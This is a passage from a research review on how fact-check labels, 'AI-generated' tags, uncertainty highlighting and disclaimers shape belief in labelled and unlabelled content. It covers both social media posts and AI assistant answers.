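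Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.019, about a fifth of that drop. The fraction was one third in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, but the rise in the first of those experiments was smaller, at 0.011. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the size of the rise matters as well as the ratio, because platforms will leave a lot of AI content unlabelled and small increases could add up.

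This rise was 0.024 and statistically significant for authentic photographs, where it made people more accurate. For unlabelled AI pictures, where a rise would make people less accurate, it was 0.011 and not significant. The difference between the two was not significant either, so we can't tell from this study whether labels make people more likely to be fooled by unlabelled AI pictures.

The largest test of the implied truth effect supports it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which a total of 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI-generated media carried labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. Labels also made people believe the labelled posts less, even when the posts' claims were true.

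Other researchers found little or no implied truth effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested text headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. "AI-generated" labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, whether a person or a program had written them, and "false" labels had no significant effect on unlabelled true headlines. These tests were exploratory, so they carry less weight than the study's main results, and the second result does not apply to unlabelled false headlines.

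*It Works When It Works* offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In an experiment on political images, seeing labelled AI images had almost no overall effect on how people judged later unlabelled AI images. The paper attributes this to two opposing effects that cancelled out. Labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic, but they also made people more sceptical in general by reminding them that fakes were circulating. If that is right, the overall effect could go in either direction, depending on how the labels look and how worried people already are about AI. But the explanation is less certain than the near-zero result, because it's harder to separate two opposing effects than to measure their total.

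### When people read an AI label as a verdict on the claim

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested the second inference, from a picture's label to the truth of the claim. They showed 24 posts, each with a caption and a picture, to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones. Half the captions in each group were true, so a label gave no information about whether to believe the caption.

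One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and the last saw the same labels but with one in three posts mislabelled. The researchers compared the first group with the other two combined. People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI pictures, but they were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. The groups did not differ on true claims with human-made pictures.

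The researchers also calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones:

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, and a *d′* of 0 means the person is guessing. The average *d′* without labels was about 0.47, which corresponds to accepting 50 percent of true claims and 32 percent of false ones. With labels it fell to 0.41, which corresponds to accepting 34 percent of false claims and still 50 percent of true ones. The fall was small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), but labels clearly didn't help people judge the claims.

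This result is more worrying than the one from the headline experiments, where unlabelled headlines really were more likely to be true. Here, unlabelled content was no more likely to be true, so people who relied on the missing label were wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the platform to label all false claims, or that the labels drew their attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks such as real photographs with false captions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

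People relied on the labels even though they doubted them. In the group where every AI picture was correctly labeled, 67.3 percent said they had noticed AI pictures without a label. The question may have prompted that answer, but the result suggests that people take a missing label as a sign that a picture isn't AI-made, even when they doubt that every AI picture is labeled.

When some labels were missing or wrong, people were worse at rejecting false claims with AI pictures than when all the labels were correct. Part of that drop may be an implied truth effect, but part is the loss of the warning on pictures that should have had one. The experiment used a survey with equal numbers of true and false claims, and the researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI pictures. Real posts that pair a true claim with an AI picture are still uncommon in the news, so the size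 of the effect on a platform could be quite different.

### When the small rise matters

Whether labels reduce or increase total belief in false posts depends on the detection rate, which is the share of false posts that get a label. In the model above, the detection rate is *c*(1 − *e*). If a label lowers belief in its own post by *W* and raises belief in each unlabelled false post by *U*, the two effects cancel out when:

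detection rate × *W* = (1 − detection rate) × *U*

which gives a break-even detection rate of *U* / (*U* + *W*). In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, *W* was 0.033 and *U* was 0.009 for false headlines, so the break-even point is about 21 percent. In the second, *W* was 13.7 percentage points and *U* was 6.4, so it is about 32 percent. The researchers themselves give one third as the threshold for both belief and sharing, which fits the sharing results better than the belief results.

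The table below applies the averages from the two experiments to different detection rates. This assumes that *W* and *U* don't change with the detection rate.

| False posts with a label | Average belief in false posts (0 to 1) | Willingness to share false posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 29.8% |
| 10% | 0.225 | 34.2% |
| 25% | 0.219 | 31.2% |
| 50% | 0.208 | 26.2% |
| 75% | 0.198 | 21.1% |

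If 1,000 false posts are each seen once and 100 of them carry a label, people become willing to share about 14 fewer of the labeled posts but about 58 more of the other 900. The net effect is roughly 44 more posts that people are willing to share. Belief also rises very slightly, by about 2 percent.

Detection rates on real platforms may well be below the break-even point. Even on X, only about 15 percent of posts with a proposed note showed one, and many false posts never have a note proposed. Posts that eventually get a label spend their first hours or days without one, and during that time they may seem more credible because other posts are labeled. According to a leaked 2017 email cited by Pennycook and colleagues, Facebook took more than three days to label an article after fact-checkers had disputed it.

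Fact-checkers also tend to label only claims that are plainly false. A misleading story built from true facts will usually go unlabelled, and readers could find it more credible because cruder falsehoods carry labels.

However, assuming that *U* stays the same is probably too pessimistic. In the model, cutting coverage from 50 to 10 percent reduces the rise in belief from 0.13 to 0.02, as long as readers know that coverage has fallen. If the 0.009 rise in the first experiment shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.0014. With labels on 10 percent of false posts, average belief would then be 0.218 instead of 0.225, slightly lower than with no labels. So the same label could slightly lower or raise average belief, depending on whether readers realise how few posts anyone checks. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people think most headlines go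 unchecked.

The experiments so far don't answer that question. A direct test would label 5 percent of false posts for one group and 50 percent for another, then compare how much each group believed the unlabeled posts. It would also need to run long enough for people to learn from experience how often labels appear, and a survey with two dozen headlines is too short for that.

The outcome is also better than the table suggests if fact-checkers concentrate on popular posts, because a simple count of posts then understates how often readers see a label. If the labelled tenth of false posts gets 40 percent of the views, the relevant detection rate is closer to 40 percent, well above both break-even points.

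Second, the table leaves out true posts, which also gain from the implied truth effect. With a detection rate of 10 percent, the first experiment's figures imply that belief rises by 0.012 for true posts and 0.005 for false ones, so discernment in belief improves slightly. Discernment in sharing falls slightly, from 11.1 to 10.3 percentage points. The benefit to true posts could be considerable on a platform where they far outnumber false ones, but a small increase in the spread of a dangerous health claim may matter more than a larger increase in the spread of ordinary news.

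Platforms can also try to reduce the effect by labelling some content as verified. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that YouTube shows "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when the file's metadata confirms it. The second headline experiment suggests that such labels can stop people from taking a missing warning as evidence that a story is true. But fact-checkers who spend time verifying true stories have less time for false ones, and unverified true stories would probably lose some credibility.

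### What users may infer when an assistant raises no objection

The same inference could arise when someone asks an AI assistant to check a text, although none of these experiments involved an assistant. If a user pastes in an article with ten factual claims and the assistant says that two are false, the user may conclude that the other eight are true. Similarly, when an assistant marks doubtful passages in its own answer, readers might assume that the unmarked passages are reliable.

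The inference could be stronger with an assistant than on a platform, because the user has good reason to think that coverage is complete. The assistant has processed the whole article, whereas a person scrolling past an unlabelled post can't tell whether anyone has looked at it. With *c* = 1 and *e* = 0.1, the multiplier for a claim that the assistant didn't object to is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. A user who considered the claim equally likely to be true or false should then raise their belief in it from 0.5 to 0.9.

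That would be right only if the assistant caught 90 percent of false claims. If it caught 60 percent and still wrongly rejected 10 percent of true ones, the multiplier would be 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, and belief should rise only to 0.69. So even when an assistant checks every claim, users can still misread a missing label, but their likely mistake is about how well it checks rather than how much it has checked.

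An assistant also has remedies that platforms lack. With little extra effort, it can say which claims it confirmed, which it rejected and which it couldn't check. This is like adding "TRUE" stamps, and the headline experiment suggests that it would reduce false confidence in the remaining claims, perhaps making people slightly too wary of them. Users can also ask about any claim the assistant passed over, but they have little reason to if they don't notice the omission or if they take it as approval.

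## When an assistant marks uncertain passages in its own answer

When an assistant marks the doubtful passages in its own answer, readers could become more likely to believe the rest, which would be an implied truth effect. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been verified when it hasn't been checked. In experiments, marks have sometimes improved people's decisions and sometimes made no difference. None of these experiments directly measured how much people believed the unmarked sentences.

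### How much credibility an unmarked sentence gains

Pennycook and colleagues' model for headlines needs only a small change to cover an assistant that reviews every sentence it writes. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, which is the share of true sentences that the assistant marks by mistake. Then:

odds that an unmarked sentence is true = odds before marking × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

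As an illustration, take an assistant whose sentences are true 90 percent of the time, with *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5. In 1,000 sentences:

1. 900 are true and 100 are false.
2. The assistant marks 45 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones, so about 53 percent of its marks fall on false sentences.
3. Of the 905 unmarked sentences, 50 are false, or 5.5 percent.

The formula gives the same answer. The odds start at 9 to 1, and multiplying by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 raises them to 17.1 to 1.

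A reader who knows these rates is right to trust unmarked sentences more, because only 5.5 percent of them are false, compared with 10 percent of all sentences. But a reader who wrongly thinks the assistant catches 90 percent of its errors would expect only 1.2 percent of unmarked sentences to be false (10 of 865), when the real rate is nearly five times as high.

Whether this misplaced trust leaves people worse off depends on how much they would have checked without the marks. A reader who checks only the marked sentences, which make up less than a tenth of the text, finds half of the errors, while one who checks a random fifth of the sentences finds about a fifth of them. At these rates, the marks do harm only if the reader would otherwise have checked more than half of the text. They would harm a lawyer who used to look up every citation and now looks up only the highlighted ones, but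 probably not a casual user.

The same rates work less well for a more accurate assistant. If 99 percent of its sentences are true, it places about 55 marks in 1,000 sentences, and only 5 of them fall on errors. Readers who keep finding that marked sentences are true may stop paying attention to the marks. To keep half of the marks on errors, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

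### How well the marks find errors

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the ways an assistant can estimate its uncertainty into three groups. The first uses the probability that the model assigned to each word as it wrote. The second asks the model to state its confidence. The third asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. All three measure how the model produces text, without checking its sentences against outside evidence.

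*SpanUQ* reports that uncertainty measured by comparing answers is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim in every answer. The detection rate can therefore be high for some errors and close to zero for others. Suppose that half of the 100 false sentences are slips that change from one attempt to the next, and the assistant marks 90 percent of them. The other half are errors that it repeats every time, and it marks 10 percent of those. Overall detection is still 50 percent, but 45 of the 50 unmarked errors are repeated ones. A user who asks the assistant again about one of these will probably get the same wrong answer.

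Hedges in ordinary prose raise a further problem, which is whether a phrase such as "I think" consistently goes with the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. They asked each question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted a given sentence:

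confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

If two of ten new answers contradict the sentence, the model's confidence in it is 0.8. For each hedging phrase, the researchers then averaged the model's confidence in all sentences that contained the phrase.

Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a different set of questions, the error rose to 0.26 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different hedging phrases also had similar averages, so a reader could learn little from which one a model used.

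The ranking of phrases by confidence looked more stable across question sets, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether a sentence has a hedge seems to be a more dependable signal than how the hedge is worded.

This study mostly tests whether models are consistent with themselves. A model that gives the same false answer ten times has a confidence of 1 by this measure, so the results don't show what share of false sentences are hedged. In one comparison with accuracy, a given hedge from GPT-5 tended to accompany higher confidence on question sets that the model answered more accurately (a correlation of 0.63, compared with only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The same hedge from GPT-5 therefore meant different things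 on easy and hard questions, and users often can't tell which kind they are asking.

Unless someone has measured what share of its errors an assistant marks, neither developers nor users know how much to trust an unmarked sentence. The consistency results suggest that this share would also vary by subject.

### Whether marks lead to better decisions

The strongest result in favour of marking comes from a shopping task. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 120 people compared pairs of SUVs and chose the one with more cargo space for its length. Everyone used a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw answers without colour marking. A second saw measurements in red if GPT-3 had given them a probability of 50 percent or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green.

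On two routine tasks, the groups did about equally well. On the last task, where the tool's first answer often contained an error, 26 percent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 percent with red, and 58 percent with red and green. The colours helped by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question on the last task, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the preceding task, where the answers were mostly right, only 5 of 24 people with colours did so.

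However, the researchers had set up the task so that the marks would be accurate and a second query would help. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first in the last task. Errors therefore tended to appear in red, and anyone who asked again got reliable figures. The experiment shows that people act on accurate marks, but it can't show how well they would do if the marks missed half of the errors or the assistant repeated its mistakes.

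Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were unrelated to whether the answer was correct. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023, and half of these answers were wrong. In two of those groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but").

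First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent and lowered agreement with the assistant from 80.9 to 74.8 percent. With impersonal hedges, 67.9 percent of final answers were correct, which was not a statistically significant improvement. People without an assistant did best, with 74.2 percent correct.

The hedges probably helped by making people more cautious, since they were random and couldn't have shown which answers were wrong. Such caution is useful when half of the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1 percent of hedged answers and 23.0 percent of unhedged ones. With an assistant that is nearly always right, the same caution would take time and prevent few mistakes.

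Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment was a close follow-up with a newer model, gpt-4o-mini, and it found no improvement. They recruited 192 people and again used eight hard medical questions, with half of the assistant's answers wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms:

- a single bar for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning
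- red shading over individual words, darker where the model had been less certain

Accuracy was 65.7 percent with no marks, 64.8 percent with shaded words, 64.6 percent with the diagram and 61.7 percent with the bar. None of the differences was significant.

Shaded words raised agreement with the assistant from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. Agreement was higher than in the group without marks for both correct answers (88.6 versus 82.7 percent) and wrong ones (57.3 versus 51.7 percent), so the gain on correct answers and the loss on wrong ones roughly cancelled out. The diagram was meant to encourage checking. It had no effect on agreement, but people who saw it clicked on sources for only 31.8 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent without marks. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability from the answer itself, without checking the sources.

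The three forms also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finer marking from the effect of a particular score or picture. The researchers chose the answers without regard to how good the uncertainty scores were, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. This is a likely reason their results were weaker than those of Spatharioti and colleagues, whose study was designed so that the marks fell on the errors.

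More explanation may help people decide what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of marking long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The simpler one labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, also called U-Lens, picked out specific doubtful details, ranked them, and explained what might be wrong with each and how to check it. Eighteen people used both systems to review an answer before passing it to a teammate, and they could check only five items each time.

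People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items that contained no error when they had sentence labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments about the items they checked were correct 72.5 percent of the time with U-Lens and 62.5 percent with labels, but with so few participants this difference was not significant. The study had no condition without marks, so it can't show whether either kind of marking is better than none.

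### Trust ratings can move separately from decisions

In several studies, people's stated trust in the assistant was a poor guide to whether the marks helped them. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, red highlighting doubled correct choices on the hard task but did not significantly change ratings of the tool's reliability, which were 4.1 out of 5 without colours and 3.8 with red. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges improved decisions but made people less willing to use the system again. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but did not improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

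*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of designs, included trust among its main outcomes. It reports two experiments with a total of 208 IBM employees. Each participant read a question, an answer with deliberate errors, and a source text to treat as correct. They saw the answer first without marking and then with six kinds of marking. Some versions coloured every phrase or word on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added numbers.

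People most liked the version that coloured every phrase. On a seven-point scale, it raised trust in the system from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. They also found the answer easier to check with it in the first experiment, but the improvement in the second was not significant.

These ratings don't show that anyone made better decisions. The text was identical in every version, so trust rose without the answer becoming more accurate. The increase could be reasonable, since a system that correctly flags its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Do and colleagues support this reading with an exploratory analysis, in which people who had first rated the answer as inaccurate gained trust when they saw the marks, and people who had rated it as accurate lost trust. But the second group contained only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in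 the other, and extreme first ratings tend to move towards the average on a second rating even without the marks. The researchers also constructed the scores themselves, so the experiments don't show how people respond to scores that are often wrong.

### Marking the reliable text as well

Colouring every phrase resembles Pennycook and colleagues' experiment with both "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps, which removed the implied truth effect for headlines. This remedy may not work for an assistant. On a platform, a "TRUE" stamp separates stories that passed a check from stories that nobody checked. An assistant that reviews every sentence has no unchecked sentences, so it would mark green exactly the text that a red-only scheme leaves plain. In the worked example, 5.5 percent of the green sentences would be false. A reader who thinks the assistant catches 90 percent of errors would be just as overconfident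 about green text as about plain text, and perhaps more so, because the reassurance is explicit.

A scale with several shades gives readers more information than two colours do. A separate mark for claims that the assistant couldn't check would again let readers tell checked claims from unchecked ones, which is why "TRUE" stamps are useful. Neither change solves errors that the model repeats consistently, because the assistant would still mark those green.

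Some evidence suggests that positive-looking marks can mislead. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 highlight the facts in their answers that came from the user's question. With the highlights, people checked answers about 25 percent faster, in 47 seconds instead of 62, and were better at recognising correct ones, but they were also more likely to accept wrong ones. The highlights showed where a fact came from, not whether it was accurate, so they are only loosely comparable to green marks, but they still made wrong answers look better supported than they were.

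### Whether people believe unmarked text more

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this in an exploratory part of their study, where they reported accuracy separately for hedged and unhedged answers. Because the questions had yes-or-no answers, these figures also show how often people agreed with the assistant.

| Answers shown | Agreed when the assistant was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
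|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

If hedges on some answers made the others more credible, people who saw hedges should have agreed with unhedged answers more often than the group that saw none. They did so when the answers were correct, by 4 to 6 percentage points, but agreement with wrong answers was 11 points lower in the first-person group and almost unchanged in the impersonal group. These results show no sign that hedges made people more likely to accept unhedged errors, and first-person hedges may have made people more careful with every answer.

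Kim and colleagues did not test these differences against the group without hedges, and the figures come from separate statistical models, so small gaps mean little. Participants could also look up the answers, so they would have caught some unhedged errors even if they believed them at first. Each hedge also applied to a whole answer, and readers who see one hedged answer and one plain answer may reason differently from readers who see one highlighted sentence within a page.

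Some participants did make the inference. One person in the first-person group said that when the AI seemed confident, they "assumed he was correct most of the time". In the U-Lens study's interviews, one participant said they "did not read the unmarked content very carefully", and another said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants raised concerns about focusing only on what the system had marked.

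However, leaving a sentence unchecked doesn't mean a participant believed it. These participants could make only five checks, so they had good reason to skip unmarked text even if they thought it might be wrong. One participant, when not in a hurry, instead put extra effort into looking for problems that the system had missed.

In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with answers more when the words were shaded, which also fits the prediction. If a wrong answer had little red in it, the pale text may have reassured them. But they could equally have agreed more because they assumed that a system with such detailed scores must be sophisticated, and the study measured agreement only with whole answers.

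The central prediction, that marking some sentences raises belief in the unmarked ones, therefore remains untested for assistants. In a simple, direct test, two groups would read the same answer containing an unmarked false sentence, but only one group would see marks on other sentences. Both would then rate how likely the false sentence was to be true. Telling some participants the real detection rate would also show whether this corrects any overconfidence, as the model implies it should.

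### Deleting a doubtful sentence instead of marking it

An assistant can also leave the doubtful sentence out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared this with marking the sentence. The researchers recruited 148 employees of their own company, who each read four biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43 percent of the facts in a biography were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

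Each participant saw one of five versions. The original had no marks. One version highlighted the doubtful parts in orange, and another highlighted the reliable parts in blue. A fourth replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", and the last made them vague, for instance by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s".

| Version | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgments | Opened the Wikipedia page |
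|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the answer more when the doubtful parts were removed or blurred than in any other version. They also made more correct judgments than when those parts were highlighted, but the improvement over the original text was not statistically significant. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people opened Wikipedia.

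The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the highlights and the test statements were based on the same human annotations of errors. Someone who rejected every statement in orange and accepted the others should have been right almost every time, but people evidently didn't use the marks that way. So even perfect detection doesn't guarantee good decisions if readers are unsure what a mark means or what to do about it.

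The test may also have favoured deletion. After a perfect clean-up, every specific fact left in the biography was true, and any test statement missing from it was false. Participants could do well by checking whether each statement appeared in the text. A real assistant that detects errors imperfectly would miss some and remove some true facts. Do and Geyer acknowledge that their strategies could hide correct content, and they say the findings don't apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

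In the worked example, deleting every marked sentence removes 50 false sentences and 45 true ones. For the assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, it removes 5 false sentences and about 50 true ones. Deleting those sentences is then better than leaving them in unmarked only if a false sentence does roughly ten times as much harm as a true one does good. That may be the case for a drug dose but not for the date of a film. So unless false alarms become rarer, the case for deletion gets weaker as assistants become more accurate.

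Do and Geyer argue for hiding doubtful content because, in ordinary conversation, a cooperative speaker doesn't say things they believe to be false. They also cite an earlier study in which programmers wondered why an AI tool highlighted its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. Their argument is convincing for sentences that are almost certainly wrong. But a cooperative speaker also mentions likely facts and says that they are unconfirmed, and in the worked example nearly half of the marked sentences are true.

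Deletion also hides the doubt. Someone who asks when a tenancy deadline falls and gets an answer without a date may not realise that the assistant had found a probable date, or that the date is worth looking up. The "[..]" in Do and Geyer's experiment at least showed that something was missing, and most of the six people they consulted on the design wanted such a sign. Readers of the vague version, which had no such sign, gave the lowest average rating for understanding when the system might be wrong, 2.97 out of 5. Readers of the version with orange highlights gave the highest, 3.69. The differences were not significant, but they run in the expected direction.

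Readers can still infer that the remaining text is more reliable when an assistant deletes uncertain passages instead of marking them. The remaining sentences are the ones that would have gone unmarked, so their error rate is still 5.5 percent. Readers who don't know about the filtering have no new reason to trust these sentences, but those who do know may overestimate how well it works, just as they might with marks. They also no longer have marked examples to help them learn how often the assistant is wrong.

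Do and Geyer suggest that the assistant hide doubtful details but let readers reveal them by moving the mouse over the text. This would keep errors out of a quick reading without deleting information, although a reader in a hurry may never look at the hidden details. An assistant can do something similar in plain text by giving the reliable part first and then saying which detail it left out, as in "The deadline is in March. I found an exact date but couldn't confirm it." The user then knows what to ask about or look up.

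## General warnings and standing disclaimers

A standing disclaimer applies to everything an assistant writes, so no sentence can seem more reliable because it lacks a warning. But the disclaimer may make readers doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. Experiments with news headlines have found this effect, though it was small. The few experiments on assistants have had mixed results on whether a disclaimer helps people reject wrong answers.

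### Why a general warning affects true items

A warning that some posts are false gives readers a reason to think that false posts are more common than they had assumed, but no help in finding them. A reader who accepts it should therefore lower the odds that each post is true by the same factor, *k*:

new odds that a post is true = old odds × *k*

Suppose *k* is 0.8, and a reader gives a true headline a 0.60 chance of being true and a false one a 0.25 chance. The odds for the true headline fall from 1.5 to 1.2, so the reader's belief in it falls to 0.55. Belief in the false headline falls to 0.21. The gap shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.33, so the reader has become more sceptical but slightly worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

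A general warning can improve discernment only if it makes people read more carefully, so that they notice errors in false items and doubt them while still believing true ones. Whether this happens depends on how easy the errors are to spot and whether the reader has time to look.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared general and specific warnings in May 2017. They showed 2,561 Americans nine political headlines, three true and six false, and asked them to rate each one's accuracy on a four-point scale. Some people first saw a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news, some saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag on four of the false headlines, and some saw both.

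| Warning | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning only | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags only | −0.24 (tagged headlines) | +0.06, not significant |
| "Rated false" tags only | −0.34 (tagged headlines) | +0.03, not significant |

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, so it didn't help people tell them apart. The tags lowered belief in the false headlines that carried them much more than the general warning did. Without any warning, people rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate 29 percent of the time. That fell to 19 percent with a "Disputed" tag and 16 percent with a "Rated false" tag.

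Adding the general warning to the tags didn't make the tags work better. In the regression results, however, the tags appear to have removed the warning's side effect of lowering belief in true headlines. Among people who saw "Rated false" tags, the warning changed belief in true headlines by −0.12 + 0.14, or about +0.02. Perhaps people directed their suspicion at the tagged headlines instead. If so, an assistant's general disclaimer might reduce belief in correct answers less when the assistant also marks specific doubtful passages, but nobody seems to have tested this.

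### The tainted truth effect

Clayton and colleagues suggest two reasons why belief in true headlines fell. The warning may have reminded people of misleading content, making them trust every headline less. Or people may have overcorrected, as eyewitnesses sometimes do. Witnesses who hear that a later account of an event contains errors tend to reject some of its correct details too, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect.

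An online experiment in April 2017 tested a general warning with political news. The 434 American participants watched a four-minute video of speeches in the House of Representatives and then read an article about them. One version of the article was accurate, another had 11 of 20 details wrong, and a third was too vague to help or mislead readers. Half the readers of each version then saw a warning that some of the article's information was inaccurate. Finally, everyone answered 20 questions about the video.

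Readers of the accurate article did not need the warning, and it lowered their scores by 8.4 percentage points on nine of the questions and by 4.9 points on the other eleven, though only the larger drop was statistically significant. They still got about 70 percent right, compared with 59 percent for people who had read the vague article, so the warning cancelled only part of the benefit of accurate information. The warning helped readers of the inaccurate article, who repeated the article's errors on 25 percent of the relevant questions instead of 33 percent.

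The warning also made the article seem less credible whether or not it contained errors. A disclaimer under an assistant's answer could have a similar effect. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, 95 of every 100 disclaimers appear under correct answers. But "can make mistakes" is milder than "some of this was inaccurate", so the effect on each correct answer is probably smaller.

### Labels that say AI wrote the text

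Readers may take an "AI-generated" label as a warning that the text could be wrong. It then works as a general warning, because it doesn't identify any error.

The best estimate of its average effect comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Unlike most experiments on labels, theirs used a probability sample, drawn at random from a list of addresses, instead of volunteers. Participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small AI icon.

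The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly lowered interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it or on general concern about misinformation. So the label seems to have mostly increased doubt about the article itself.

Wang and colleagues connect the result with algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a program's output less than a person's. Altay and Gilardi attribute a similar result with headlines to readers assuming that AI did all the work. Unfamiliarity with AI also seems to matter. Half of the British participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect was 0.16 points smaller for them. That implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. If unfamiliarity does matter, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024 as more people have used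 AI.

This experiment used a single topic and had no false version of the article, so it can't show whether the label helps people tell true from false. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang compared accurate and false posts, and their result was worse than a uniform loss of trust. In spring 2024, they showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, of which four were accurate and four were based on known rumours. A random selection carried a red notice saying the content was AI-generated.

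The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones. The drop for accurate posts was larger among readers who disliked AI. The rise for false posts was smaller among these readers, but only when the posts were about food safety.

Lin and Zhang propose that people see machines as objective, which lends support to false claims that sound factual, and as cold, which may count against accurate posts that explain and advise. They add that Chinese public discussion is relatively optimistic about AI, which could explain why Western studies have not found the same pattern. However, they didn't measure any of these beliefs about machines. Participants also didn't know which posts were false, so the explanation works only if the false posts differed from the accurate ones in some way that readers could sense, such as their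 style.

Another, simpler possibility is that the notice merely made people less sure of their judgment, which would move ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that test readers rated above 3.5 and false ones that they rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so accurate posts would lose credibility and false ones would gain it, even if nobody thought of machines as objective.

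The main weakness is that only four of the posts were false, and all came from two health topics, so it's hard to know whether the rise would occur with other false posts. The researchers checked for differences between individual posts and found no significant ones, but acknowledge that eight posts gave the check little power. The number of participants is less of a concern, since each person rated eight posts and the statistical result was very strong. The fall for accurate posts agrees with the British result, so it deserves more confidence than the rise for false ones, which needs repeating with many more posts and in other countries.

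People chatting with an assistant usually already know that an AI is writing, so a label saying so adds little. The label matters more when the text leaves the chat, such as when a user pastes it into a newsletter. There, the label may make readers trust the text slightly less even when it is correct, and it may also affect how much they trust the unlabelled texts around it.

### Notices that an assistant can make mistakes

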